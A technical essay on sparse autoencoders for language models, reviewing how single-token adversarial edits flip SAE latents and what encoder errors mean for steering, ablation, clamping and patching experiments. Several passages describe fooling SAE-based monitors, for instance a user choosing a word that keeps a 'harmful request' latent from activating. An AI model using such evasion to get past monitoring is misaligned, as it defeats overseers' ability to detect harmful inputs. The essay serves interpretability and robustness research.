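# Whether steering, ablation and patching with sparse autoencoder features can be trusted when the encoder can be fooled

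## How a sparse autoencoder reads and writes a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. Its encoder turns a vector of that activity into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the original vector. Each position in the list is called a latent. Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts on which it is nonzero, so one might be named "French" and another "refusal". They then add some of the decoder's vector for the "refusal" latent to the model's activity, or remove it, and see how the model's output changes.

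Small changes to a text, sometimes to a single word, can switch a latent off without changing what the text means. For example, a "refusal" latent might switch off when one word is swapped in a reply that is still plainly a refusal. Whether an experiment that steered the model with that latent is still evidence of anything depends largely on how an SAE is built. An SAE computes its latents from the activations with one set of weights, the encoder, and experimenters steer with another set, the decoder, so an error in one need not be an error in the other.

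### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation vector, written $h$ below. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model whose vector had 512 entries; larger models have thousands. Later layers get their information about the text through these vectors, so an experimenter can change what the model writes next by overwriting $h$ partway through a run.

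An entry of $h$ usually tracks more than one thing. In that small model, one entry responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. SAEs rest on the working assumption that the meaningful units are directions in the space of activation vectors, and that $h$ is roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A feature here is something like a property of the input, but nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human could understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. They leaned towards the last but said they weren't overly attached to it. The lack of a settled definition matters when someone claims that a direction stands for a particular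 concept.

Superposition means that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but, as Elhage and colleagues point out, for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. The price is interference: one active feature looks like slight activity in others. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the squeeze with three colours and only two dimensions. Suppose the three directions sit 120 degrees apart. Red alone, at strength 1, then scores 1 against the red direction and −0.5 against each of the others, and a reader that throws away negative scores gets the right answer. If red and green are both present at strength 1, the scores come out at 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the same reader finds each colour at half its true strength. So the scheme works well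 when features are rare and seldom coincide. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, accordingly put two conditions on the term: the directions must overlap, and some single reading procedure must still recover each feature's value to a stated tolerance. (In their vocabulary the thing that reads is a "decoder". In an SAE the encoder has that job.)

### The encoder and the decoder

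An SAE tries to undo superposition with two equations, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give in essentially this form:

$$z = \varphi(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The first equation is the encoder. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_{enc}$ is a vector $e_i$ of the same length as $h$. The encoder multiplies $e_i$ and $h$ entry by entry, sums the products, and adds a constant from $b_{enc}$ to get a raw score for latent $i$. The function $\varphi$ then sets most of the raw scores to zero, and its output for latent $i$ is the encoder reading, $z_i$. The second equation is the decoder. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$, and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its reading, plus a constant vector. The readings change from token to token, but the directions stay fixed once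 training ends. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 131,072 directions for their 512-entry vectors. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with up to about 34 million directions for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model.

The SAE is trained to reconstruct $h$ closely with few nonzero readings. Neither objective involves the model's output, so training doesn't use the effects of the SAE's directions on later layers. Bricken and colleagues point out that those effects can therefore serve as a check on the features it found. This is a large part of why people intervene on features.

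The reconstruction is rarely exact, and the difference, $h - \hat{h}$, is called the reconstruction residual. In the colour example, an encoder that scores $h$ against the three directions and drops negative scores assigns red and green 0.5 each when both are really 1. The decoder then rebuilds half of the vector, and the other half goes into the residual. The residual can therefore contain part of a feature that has a correct direction in the dictionary, as well as anything for which the dictionary has no direction.

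The function $\varphi$ determines which latents stay on, and three versions are common. ReLU keeps every positive score and zeroes the rest. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores; *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to SAEs for language models. JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold, which is learned separately for each latent. For example, if five latents have raw scores 3.1, 2.4, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.8, ReLU keeps the first four, TopK with $k = 2$ keeps the first two, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 keeps the first three.

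The activation rules differ in how a latent's reading reaches zero. Under ReLU, the reading falls gradually to zero as the latent's score falls. Under JumpReLU, it drops straight to zero from the threshold value. Under TopK, a latent can switch off even though its own score hasn't changed, because another latent's score has risen above it. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) gives this dependence on other latents as a reason for replacing TopK with JumpReLU after training, so that each latent could be computed without the others. The replacement changed some of the readings but none of the decoder directions.

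Nothing in the two equations ties $e_i$ to $d_i$. Gao and colleagues start training with the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder (its transpose), but only as a starting point, and there is a good reason for the two to drift apart. Write $w_j$ for the model's own feature directions and $f_j$ for their strengths. Leaving out the constant and any noise, the raw score of latent $i$ is

$$e_i \cdot h = (e_i \cdot w_i)\,f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (e_i \cdot w_j)\,f_j$$

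The first term is the signal. The second is what Shi and colleagues call cross-talk, and a good reading vector keeps it small. Suppose one feature lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). Reading the first feature with its own direction also picks up 0.6 of the second. The vector (1, −0.75) picks up none of the second feature, because it is at right angles to it, and still scores the first at exactly 1. In this example, the best vector for reading the first feature is about 37 degrees away from the vector that writes it.

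*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) describes a variant that works without the encoder. It keeps the trained dictionary and, for each new input, runs an optimisation to find the few readings that best rebuild $h$. The paper also proves that the ordinary encoder must sometimes fall short of the best sparse code once there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together. In the colour example, a correct encoder would read red as 1 when red is alone, when it comes with green and when it comes with blue. These are three points of the plane that don't lie on one line, so a raw score that equals 1 at all three equals 1 everywhere, including where only green is present. Some encoder errors therefore come from the one-step design and would remain even if every decoder direction were perfect.

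### Five ways to intervene

Steering, the simplest intervention, adds a chosen multiple of a decoder direction to $h$. For example, when someone asks for a pancake recipe, the experimenter can add five units of the "French" direction at every token and check whether the recipe comes out in French.

Clamping sets a latent to a chosen value, regardless of the value the encoder computes. Suppose a "formal tone" latent has a value of 2 on one word of an email and 0 on the next. Clamping it at 6 sets both values to 6, whereas steering by 6 would be equivalent to setting them to 8 and 6.

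Latent ablation sets a latent's reading to zero and removes its contribution from the activations. For example, if a "complaint" latent has a reading of 3 on a word in a hotel review, the experimenter subtracts three times the latent's direction from the activations at that word and checks whether the model still summarizes the review as negative.

Latent patching needs two inputs. The experimenter runs the model on "The keys", notes the value of a "plural" latent, and writes that value into a second run on "The key". If the model's next word changes from "is" to "are", the latent's value seems to have carried the noun's grammatical number.

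Projection removal deletes the entire component of the activation vector $h$ along a decoder direction, regardless of which features contributed to it, and doesn't use the encoder. Deleting a "football" direction from the activations on a sports page would probably remove some of "rugby" too, since the two directions are likely to overlap.

### Four kinds of claim

Calling a latent a "refusal" latent can mean at least four things, and what an intervention is evidence for depends on which of them someone wants to claim. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example from Qwen3, a family of openly available models. They paired a request for help with hacking into a computer system with a reply that declined, ran the activations on the reply through the encoder, and looked for latents that were active often and strongly.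 For the smallest model, they chose latent 10661 at layer 18. They then steered with the decoder, adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction at every token position except the first.

A detection claim is an inference about a particular text, such as that a reply contains a refusal because latent 10661 is active on it. Researchers can check such claims by comparing the latent's readings with human labels on a set of texts, without changing the model's activations.

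An effect claim is about how adding a direction to a model's activations changes its behavior, for example that adding a certain amount of the direction makes the model refuse more often. We can test this by counting refusals with and without the addition, and ideally also after adding the same amount of other directions.

A use claim is about a run that has already happened, for example that the model relied on a particular direction when it declined to explain how to pick a lock. Showing that the direction can cause a refusal doesn't establish this, just as knowing that sleeping pills put people to sleep doesn't establish that someone who slept last night took one. Evidence for a use claim has to come from changing the activations that were already present on that input.

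An identity claim is about what a direction means, for example that it stands for refusal rather than apology, the harmfulness of the request, or a chatbot's stock phrases. He et al. count a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This score is workable for an effect claim but is weak evidence for an identity claim, because a direction that only made the model apologise would also raise it.

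Others have drawn similar distinctions. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a feature, changing behaviour through it, and showing that the network used a property on a specific example as separate benefits of a good decomposition. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, and warn that one level doesn't always imply the next. Their levels match the four claims here only loosely. Accessibility, which means that a reader can recover the feature's value, is close to detection. Identification requires recovering the feature's direction, which an identity claim presupposes, though an identity claim also requires the name to be right. Causal deployment requires that an intervention move behaviour "through the claimed pathway", which is more than an effect claim requires and close to a use claim.

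Suppose someone changes one word of the input and latent 10661 drops to zero, though the model still declines. The detection claim is then false for that input. This doesn't refute the effect claim, because the column of $W_{dec}$ that He and colleagues added is unchanged, and they counted refusals in the model's replies.

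## How a one-token change can flip a latent's reading

These flips are easy to produce on purpose. In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced one token of a text, or added one at the end, and searched for the token that would change the SAE's readings most. One edit turned the headline "Colgate to cut workforce" into "Colgate mycelium cut workforce". Latent 86163, the fourth most active on the original headline, dropped to rank 1,247 and switched off. The paper was published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, as *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*.

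They worry mainly about monitoring. If a company uses a "harmful request" latent to decide which prompts to block, a user who wants to get past the monitor has a reason to look for a word that keeps the latent from activating.

### The edits and the scoring

Li and colleagues attacked SAEs for three openly available models: JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and a TopK SAE for Meta's Llama 3 8B. The texts came from four datasets: harmful requests (AdvBench), news headlines (AG News), sentences from film reviews (SST2), and sentences about art and science. Each setting used 200 pairs of texts, with one text to edit and another on an unrelated topic.

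After each text, they added a short prompt asking for a summary, and they took the SAE's readings at the end of that prompt. The token they changed was therefore not the one whose activation vector they read, so the edit could affect the reading only through the information the model carries from earlier tokens to later ones.

An automated search chose the new token. In general terms, it used the model's gradients to shortlist promising tokens, tried a sample of them, and kept whichever moved the readings furthest in the desired direction. There were four possible goals:

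| | The whole code | A single latent |
|---|---|---|
| **Untargeted** | Make the readings as different as possible from the original text's | Switch off one of the most active latents, or switch on one of the least active |
| **Targeted** | Make the readings resemble those of the unrelated text | Flip a latent that is on for one text of the pair and off for the other |

With the choice between replacing a token and appending one, this makes eight settings.

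For a single latent, an edit succeeds if it turns a nonzero reading into zero or the reverse. For the whole code, Li and colleagues used an overlap score, the share of the $k$ most active latents that two texts have in common. They set $k$ to the number of nonzero latents on the unrelated text. If $k$ were 5 and two of the original top five latents were still in the top five after the edit, the overlap would be 40%.

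This score doesn't measure how large the readings are, so an edit that halved every reading would leave the overlap at 100%. It also compares lists of fixed length, so each latent that enters the list displaces another. If 100 latents are active on a sentence and an edit switches on 30 strong new ones, the overlap falls to 70% even if all the original 100 are still active.

### What one token could do

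A one-token change cut the overlap between the edited text's top latents and the original's to roughly 20–30%, which is about what two unrelated texts share. In the four targeted examples that Li and colleagues print, the text and its unrelated partner shared 27–29% of their top latents before any edit, though some of this overlap probably comes from the summary prompt, which was the same for every text.

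Pushing the readings towards those of a particular unrelated text also worked, and the overlap with the target nearly doubled. Replacing "sales" with "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August" raised the share of its top latents that it had in common with the sports headline "Legendary double for El Guerrouj" from 27.1% to 61.3%.

The search could manipulate over 60% of the individual latents chosen, and it could switch off about 90%. It consistently failed to switch on the latents with the lowest activation. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these are dead, meaning that no input activates them. In the targeted setting, each chosen latent was on for one of the two texts, so none of them were dead. The success rates therefore depend on how the latents were picked, and they aren't shares of the whole dictionary.

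The main results come from one layer per model, somewhat past the middle. Li and colleagues repeated the whole-code attacks at other layers and found that readings in deeper layers were easier to disrupt but harder to push towards a chosen target. Edits found with one model also disturbed the readings in others, though less. They ran all of this on a single GPU and think a larger search would probably do better.

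### Whether the edited texts still mean the same

A changed reading is an error only if the thing the latent stands for is still there. To address this, Li and colleagues assume that the meaning of a text shifts roughly in proportion to the number of tokens edited, so a one-token edit changes the meaning only slightly. This is doubtful for individual words, since inserting "not" is a one-token edit that can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

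Many of the tokens the search found are nonsense in context, and some replace an important word. "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" became "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views" (UITableView is a component in Apple's programming tools), and the overlap fell to 23.8%. But the new headline no longer names the retailer, so arguably a latent for retail chains should switch off and one for computer code should switch on.

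The cases that look most like plain misreadings involve some latents with clear meanings that Li and colleagues picked from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents. This time they took the reading at the word on which the latent was active. One latent in Gemma 2 9B responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". It was active on "hurled" in a sentence about a man who, though stabbed several times, grabbed a radio and hurled it against a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched it off at "hurled", although the man still throws the radio. These examples are hand-picked and come without a success rate.

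A fall in overlap from 100% to 25% is a large change in the set of active latents, but nobody can convert it into an amount of meaning lost or misread. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared such overlaps with people's judgements about concepts, such as how typical a robin or a penguin is of birds. For most categories the two were essentially uncorrelated. The overlaps followed the similarity of the model's own activation vectors more closely. A second test put adjectives in front of nouns, on the reasoning that a yellow shovel is no less a shovel. Again, changes in the active set didn't match people's sense of how much the concept had changed.

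### Synonyms

To see what happens without an adversary, Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write 50 versions of each text, each with one token replaced by a synonym, and averaged the results. Overlap with the original fell to between 66.2% (Llama 3 8B) and 73.4% (Gemma 2 2B with the smaller of its two SAEs), but none of the selected latents switched on or off in any of the five SAEs.

Around 30% of the list changed while no chosen latent flipped, probably because the test used the most active and least active latents. The most active ones needed the largest drop in activation to switch off. The least active ones had also resisted the adversarial search, so synonyms unsurprisingly failed to switch them on. The latents that left the list were presumably weaker ones near the bottom, and some may have stayed on but been outranked.

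Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, give direct evidence that latents near the cutoff are more likely to switch off. They paraphrased texts and recorded which latents dropped out of a TopK SAE for GPT-2, an old and small language model. The paraphrases switched off 94.1% of the active latents closest to the cutoff, but only 0.6% of those furthest above it. One latent held the last of 128 places by a margin of 0.022, and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. A small change in the activation vector can switch off a latent that close to the cutoff.

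An adversarial search for the right token could switch off about 90% of chosen latents, but in the synonym test, ordinary rewording left the strongest latents unaffected. A researcher who reads a few strong latents on untampered text can therefore trust the readings much more than one who compares whole codes or monitors users with a motive to cheat.

This comparison may be misleading because nonsense tokens may move the activation vector further than synonyms do. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) demonstrates a similar problem in models of brain recordings. Latents seemed to respond specifically to the removal of alpha waves, a rhythm in the recordings, but much of this apparent preference disappeared once the control edits distorted the signal by the same amount. The paper also notes that target and control edits to text may displace the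 model's representation by different amounts, and that nobody has tested whether matching them would change the conclusions. Li and colleagues didn't match their synonyms and adversarial tokens in this way.

Non-adversarial edits can also shift latents' readings in a consistent direction. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) used 1,000 prompts and 27 SAEs to compare small changes to wording or punctuation with larger changes around the text, such as an added irrelevant sentence or a formatting wrapper. They looked for latents whose readings repeatedly moved in the same direction. In all 27 SAEs, these shifts were larger for the added context and wrappers than for the small edits. On variants not used to choose the latents, readings moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen latents from the same pool.

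### Did the encoder fail, or did the activations change?

The change in the SAE's latents might only reflect the odd token's effect on the model itself. Li and colleagues therefore ran a control with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that multiply the activation vector by a fixed vector $v$, add a constant, and output yes or no depending on the sign of the result. They trained one for each dataset and model, to detect whether a request was harmful, whether a headline was about business, whether a review was positive, or whether a sentence was about art or the humanities. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on unedited texts.

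They then gave each probe 600 edited texts. The share of cases in which it missed the concept rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The largest rise was for film reviews in Gemma 2 2B. There was no rise for Llama 3 8B on three of the four datasets. They also read the model's summaries of some edited texts, and the strange tokens rarely appeared in those summaries.

This is decent evidence that the model still represented the general subject of the text, but much weaker evidence that the flips were encoder errors. The encoder is a fixed function of the activation vector $h$, so a reading can change only if $h$ does. If the edit changes $h$ by $\delta$, the probe's score changes by $v \cdot \delta$ and the raw score of latent $i$ changes by $e_i \cdot \delta$, where $e_i$ is the latent's encoder vector. The first can be zero while the second is large. For example, suppose $h$ has two entries,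 the probe reads the first and the latent reads the second. If an edit moves $h$ from (4, 3) to (4, 0), the probe's score stays the same and the latent correctly drops from 3 to 0.

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, so they can change a great deal in ways that a single probe doesn't detect. A probe can also miss movement along its own direction, since a score that falls from 4 to 1 still counts as a yes. The probes tested only for the original concept, not for whether the model had also begun to represent the subject of the unrelated text, which would be useful to know when a targeted attack doubles the overlap.

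According to the conference abstract, the attacks work "without notably affecting the base LLM's activations". The probes show only that the edited activations mostly stayed on the same side of one boundary per dataset. A model could represent a detail, such as someone throwing something, more faintly or not at all without any effect on a probe for a general topic such as business.

It would help to know how far the activation moved along the flipped latent's own decoder direction, $d_i$. If it hardly moved there and the reading still went to zero, the encoder would be the obvious suspect. Li and colleagues don't report this. Even if they had, a fall along $d_i$ would have been ambiguous, as the three-colour example shows. Suppose the red latent switches off when its raw score is below 0.6. With red alone at strength 1, the score is 1 and the latent is on. There are two ways to bring the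 score down to 0.5:

- Red itself fades from 1 to 0.5. The model now represents less red, and the lower score is accurate.
- Red stays at 1 and green appears at strength 1. The two directions partly cancel, and the latent switches off although there is as much red as before.

The activation lies at 0.5 along the red direction in both cases, so that measurement can't distinguish them. The slower method described by O'Neill and colleagues could distinguish them here, by keeping the dictionary and searching for the readings that best rebuild $h$. Restricted to readings of zero or more, it would find half a unit of red in the first case and a full unit each of red and green in the second. Nobody seems to have run it on Li and colleagues' edited texts, which would show how many of the lost latents it could recover from the same activations.

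TopK keeps only the highest-scoring latents, so some latents in the Llama results may also have switched off only because other latents' scores rose above theirs, with no change in the feature or in their own scores.

The experiments show that a latent's reading can go to zero while the model still represents the broad subject of the text. This undermines a detection claim based on that reading, at least where someone has an incentive to tamper with the input. It is still unknown how many of the flips were encoder errors and how many correctly reflected a changed activation.

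### What Li and colleagues conclude

Li and colleagues didn't steer with, ablate or patch any latent, before or after flipping it. Their description of an SAE includes the decoder, but neither the search nor the scores use it. We can only infer what the results imply for steering, ablation and patching from how each one uses the encoder.

The authors conclude that SAE readings are fragile and may be ill-suited to monitoring and oversight. The conference version limits this conclusion to readings without further denoising or postprocessing. The authors say the result is not a verdict against SAEs, and they hope later work will separate the reliable signals from the noise. One way they suggest is to use their attacks to find and discard the latents that are easiest to flip. They expect related tools such as transcoders (which are trained to imitate one of the model's components rather than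 to rebuild an activation vector) to have the same weakness, but they didn't test any.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have directly replicated the attack or published a rebuttal. Mei and Ma cite it without repeating it, as do Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*. Saiyed et al. found that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed. This result describes the model's behaviour and doesn't show whether the readings are stable.

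### Attempts to build a sturdier encoder

The most detailed proposal comes from Huang and colleagues, who wanted latents in TopK SAEs to stay active when a text is paraphrased. To find out what made latents drop out, they trained SAEs for GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, and found that $k$ had a large effect and dictionary size had little. They concentrated on rare latents, defined as those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time. A rare latent that was active on a text stayed active on its paraphrase 64.5% of the time with $k = 32$ but only 49.7% of the time with $k = 128$, although the larger $k$ gave better reconstructions. A larger $k$ lets in more latents whose scores are barely higher than those just below the cutoff.

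Training the SAE to leave a wider gap at the cutoff was a poor fix. Reconstruction error roughly quadrupled, about a quarter of the latents that had been in use went dead, and rare latents became less stable than before. A penalty on the individual latents that drop out worked better. During training, the SAE is given a text and its paraphrase. For each latent that is active on the text, the penalty compares its raw score on the paraphrase with the scores just below the cutoff there, and applies if the latent isn't clearly ahead of them. The gap at the cutoff stays as narrow as it was, but the latents that were active on the original are more likely to score above the cutoff on the paraphrase.

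The method raised the survival rate of rare latents in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5% on texts not used to design it, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Rare latents still dropped out nearly 45% of the time. The method also carried over poorly to other models. Survival rose by 1.7 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where rare latents already survived 93% of the time, and fell by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B, which is within the noise. Huang and colleagues measured survival on a single averaged activation vector per text, so the figures may differ for readings taken token by token. They leave open whether the latents that drop out correspond to concepts a person would miss, and whether the gains improve interpretation in practice.

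Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replace random tokens in the text during SAE training. They aim to reduce SAEs' reliance on features that usually occur together, which can leave a general latent inactive whenever a more specific one is active. They report that this problem becomes less common, classifiers that use the latents perform better, and performance drops less on unfamiliar kinds of text.

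Paraphrases and random replacements are not much like a token found by deliberate search, so a latent that stays active under a typical rewording may still be turned off by a particular word. It is an open question whether either method would withstand an attack like that of Li and colleagues. Both methods also train the SAE differently, and Huang and colleagues' penalty is added to the ordinary reconstruction objective, which trains the decoder as well as the encoder. The more robust SAE may therefore have different decoder directions, and a steering result obtained with the old "refusal" latent would have to be checked again with the latent that replaces it.

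## What encoder errors do to steering, ablation and patching

Suppose a one-token edit wrongly switches off a "refusal" latent, and an experimenter who hasn't noticed ablates that latent on the edited text. The ablation does nothing, because it subtracts the latent's activation times its decoder direction, and the activation is zero. Steering by adding five units of the same direction would still add all five. An encoder error can therefore ruin an ablation without affecting steering that uses the same latent on the same text.

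### Why the error changes only the dose

Assume for now that the decoder direction $d_j$ matches a feature the model uses, so that only the encoder is at fault. If $r$ is the residual, the decoder equation gives

$$h = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i d_i + r$$

Now replace the reading $z_j$ with a chosen value $c$ and leave every other term as it was, including the residual. The result is

$$h_{new} = h + (c - z_j)\,d_j$$

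*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) edits language models in this way. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) does the same with models that control robots.

The encoder affects this edit only through the number $z_j$. Let $f_j$ be the true strength of the feature, and suppose the encoder gets it wrong by $\varepsilon$, so that $z_j = f_j + \varepsilon$. The correct edit is $(c - f_j)\,d_j$, but the actual edit differs from it by $-\varepsilon\,d_j$, so the activation ends up with $c - \varepsilon$ of the feature instead of $c$. Whatever the error's cause or size, the edit still moves the activation along $d_j$. For example, misreading the "refusal" feature can't turn an edit along the "refusal" direction into one along the "French" direction. The error changes the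 size of the edit, and a large enough error can also flip its sign.

Errors in the other latents' readings cancel out. If the encoder also misses "French" on this text, the contribution of "French" is in the residual instead of the sum, and the edit does not change it.

To get from the activation to the output, let $F$ be some measure of what the model does, such as the log-probability that its next word is "Sorry". For a small edit,

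$$F(h_{new}) \approx F(h) + (\nabla F(h) \cdot d_j)\,(c - z_j)$$

The slope $\nabla F(h) \cdot d_j$ measures how fast the output changes as the activation moves along $d_j$. It depends on the model's later layers and the direction, but not on the encoder. Guo and colleagues note that this holds even for encoders with a hard threshold, whose readings jump. A misreading of $\varepsilon$ changes the predicted effect by $-\varepsilon$ times the slope, so the same misreading matters a lot for some latents and hardly at all for others. In an example that Guo and colleagues picked after the fact, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating one latent raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403, while ablating another moved the activation four times as far but barely changed the probability.

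They also tested the approximation on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and simple sums. For small steps, the typical measured effect matched the prediction to within about 0.1%. For steps as large as the latent's highest observed reading, the predicted sign was still right for nearly all latents. At five times that size, the measured effect per unit differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. So the formula is a decent guide to misreadings of ordinary size, but not to very strong steering.

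When a model's behavior responds nonlinearly to an edit, a modest error in the size of the edit can reverse the conclusion. Jin and colleagues multiplied latents' readings in $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot-control model, by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 (full ablation) and 1 (no edit). The success rate on simulated tasks rose from near zero to normal over a narrow range of $\alpha$. Suppose the encoder reads one of these latents 20% too low. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 then removes only 80% of the feature, as $\alpha = 0.2$ would with a correct reading. If the success rate is already normal at $\alpha = 0.2$, the ablation leaves it unchanged and the latent looks unimportant.

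A token that flips the latent also changes the activation from $h$ to $h'$, at the token's own position and possibly at every later one. The decoder direction $d_j$ stays the same, but the slope for the edited text is $\nabla F(h') \cdot d_j$, which could be smaller than the original slope or have the opposite sign. A steering result from the original text is still true of that text. Whether it carries over to the edited text is an open question, because Guo and colleagues worked with unattacked prompts and Li and colleagues didn't steer.

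### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, a latent has decoder direction $d = (1, 0)$, encoder vector $(1, -0.5)$, no bias, and a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5. The activation vector is $h = (2, 0.4)$ on the original text and $h' = (2, 3.4)$ after changing one token.

The raw score on the original text is $2 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.8$, which is above the threshold, so the reading is 1.8. On the edited text the score is $2 - 0.5 \times 3.4 = 0.3$, and the reading is 0. The activation hasn't moved along $d$ at all. This is how much each intervention leaves along $d$:

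| Intervention | Original text (reading 1.8) | Edited text (reading 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Latent ablation | 0.2 | 2 |
| Clamping to 3 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Steering by 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Projection removal | 0 | 0 |

Whether the reading of 0 is an error depends on which features the model has. Suppose the second feature lies along $(0, 1)$. Then the first feature has strength 2 in both texts. The encoder reads it slightly too low on the original and misses it on the edited text, where ablation removes none of it.

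But suppose the second feature lies along $(0.5, 1)$ instead. The original activation is then 1.8 units of the first feature plus 0.4 of the second, and the edited activation is 0.3 of the first plus 3.4 of the second:

$$0.3 \times (1, 0) + 3.4 \times (0.5, 1) = (2, 3.4)$$

Now the raw scores of 1.8 and 0.3 are correct, and the threshold turns 0.3 into 0. Ablation leaves 2 units along $d$ on the edited text, but 1.7 of them belong to the second feature and should stay. Projection removal deletes those 1.7 units too. The best intervention therefore differs between the two cases even though the table is the same.

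### Steering by a fixed amount

*No Matter Who You Are* (2026), which uses SAE latents to study sycophancy, steers by changing the activation $h$ to $h + \alpha\,d_j$, where $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$ and $\alpha$ sets how much of it is added. The formula doesn't use the encoder's output, so once someone has chosen the latent and $\alpha$, an encoder error on the text can't affect the edit.

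Steering adds a fixed amount to a feature's activation, so the level it reaches depends on where it started. Adding 3 units raises a feature from 2 to 5, but raises one that has dropped to 0.3 only to 3.3.

Some edits that people might call steering do use the reading. In the robot experiments, Jin and colleagues also multiplied readings by factors above 1. Scaling one latent by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl about 6 cm higher on average, and it still completed the task in all 30 trials. If the encoder had wrongly read that latent as zero, scaling it would have had no effect. "We steered at strength 2" could mean adding two units or doubling the reading, and only the addition would be unaffected by a flip.

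### Latent ablation

When the encoder wrongly outputs zero for a feature, ablating that feature leaves the model's output unchanged. This can look like evidence that the model didn't rely on the feature, but the ablation never removed it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent's decoder direction can be correct even if the encoder never activates the latent when the feature is present.

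An ablation can have no effect for other reasons. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, gives two of them as reasons to prefer steering. Several latents may carry the same information, so removing one leaves the others in place. The model may also hold the information at more than one token and recover it from there. In both cases the ablation did change the activation, so researchers can tell these cases from a false zero by reporting the readings next to the effects. If the reading was zero, the result is not evidence for or against the model using the information.

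Encoder errors can also make the model seem to use a feature it didn't use. Suppose a "refusal" latent has an activation of 3 on a weather report, even though the model isn't representing refusal. Ablating the latent subtracts 3 units of refusal that weren't there, which pushes the model away from refusal. If the output changes, the model will seem to have relied on refusal to write about the weather. Li and colleagues' search could switch some latents on as well as off, so someone could cause this error deliberately.

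Some experimenters ablate a feature by replacing its reading with its average over many texts instead of with zero. If the average is 1.5 and the encoder reads zero for a feature present at strength 2, this ablation adds 1.5 and raises the feature to 3.5.

Even when an effect is averaged over texts, the share of it that the encoder misses can differ from the share of texts with a flip. The effect of ablation on each text is approximately minus the slope times the reading, and Guo and colleagues show that the slope and the reading can vary together. For a substantial share of latents, this joint variation contributed more to the average effect than the product of the average slope and average reading. An encoder that misses a feature on 5% of texts could therefore miss almost none of the effect, or much more than 5% of it if those are the texts on which the output is most sensitive to the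 feature.

### Clamping and patching

Clamping to $c$ leaves the feature at $c - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the encoder's reading minus the true value. If the encoder reads 2 units too low, a clamp to 3 produces 5, and the resulting behaviour may reflect a higher value than intended. The same error matters much less for a clamp to 30, which produces 32. Encoder errors therefore affect clamping to large values almost as little as they affect fixed steering, but the straight-line approximation is also least reliable at those values.

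Latent patching depends on two readings, and either can be wrong. Suppose a "plural" feature has strength 4 in "The keys" and strength 1 in "The key". Patching from the plural text into the singular one should add 3 units and make "are" more likely. Misreadings change this as follows:

- If the encoder misses the feature in "The keys", the patch writes 0 into "The key". It subtracts 1 unit and makes "are" less likely.
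- If the encoder misses it in "The key", the patch adds 4 units and takes the feature to 5.
- If the encoder misses it in both, the patch does nothing.

The errors cancel when both readings are off by the same amount. This could happen if the same distracting phrase appears in both texts, but relying on this would be risky because a threshold can switch one latent off and leave the other on.

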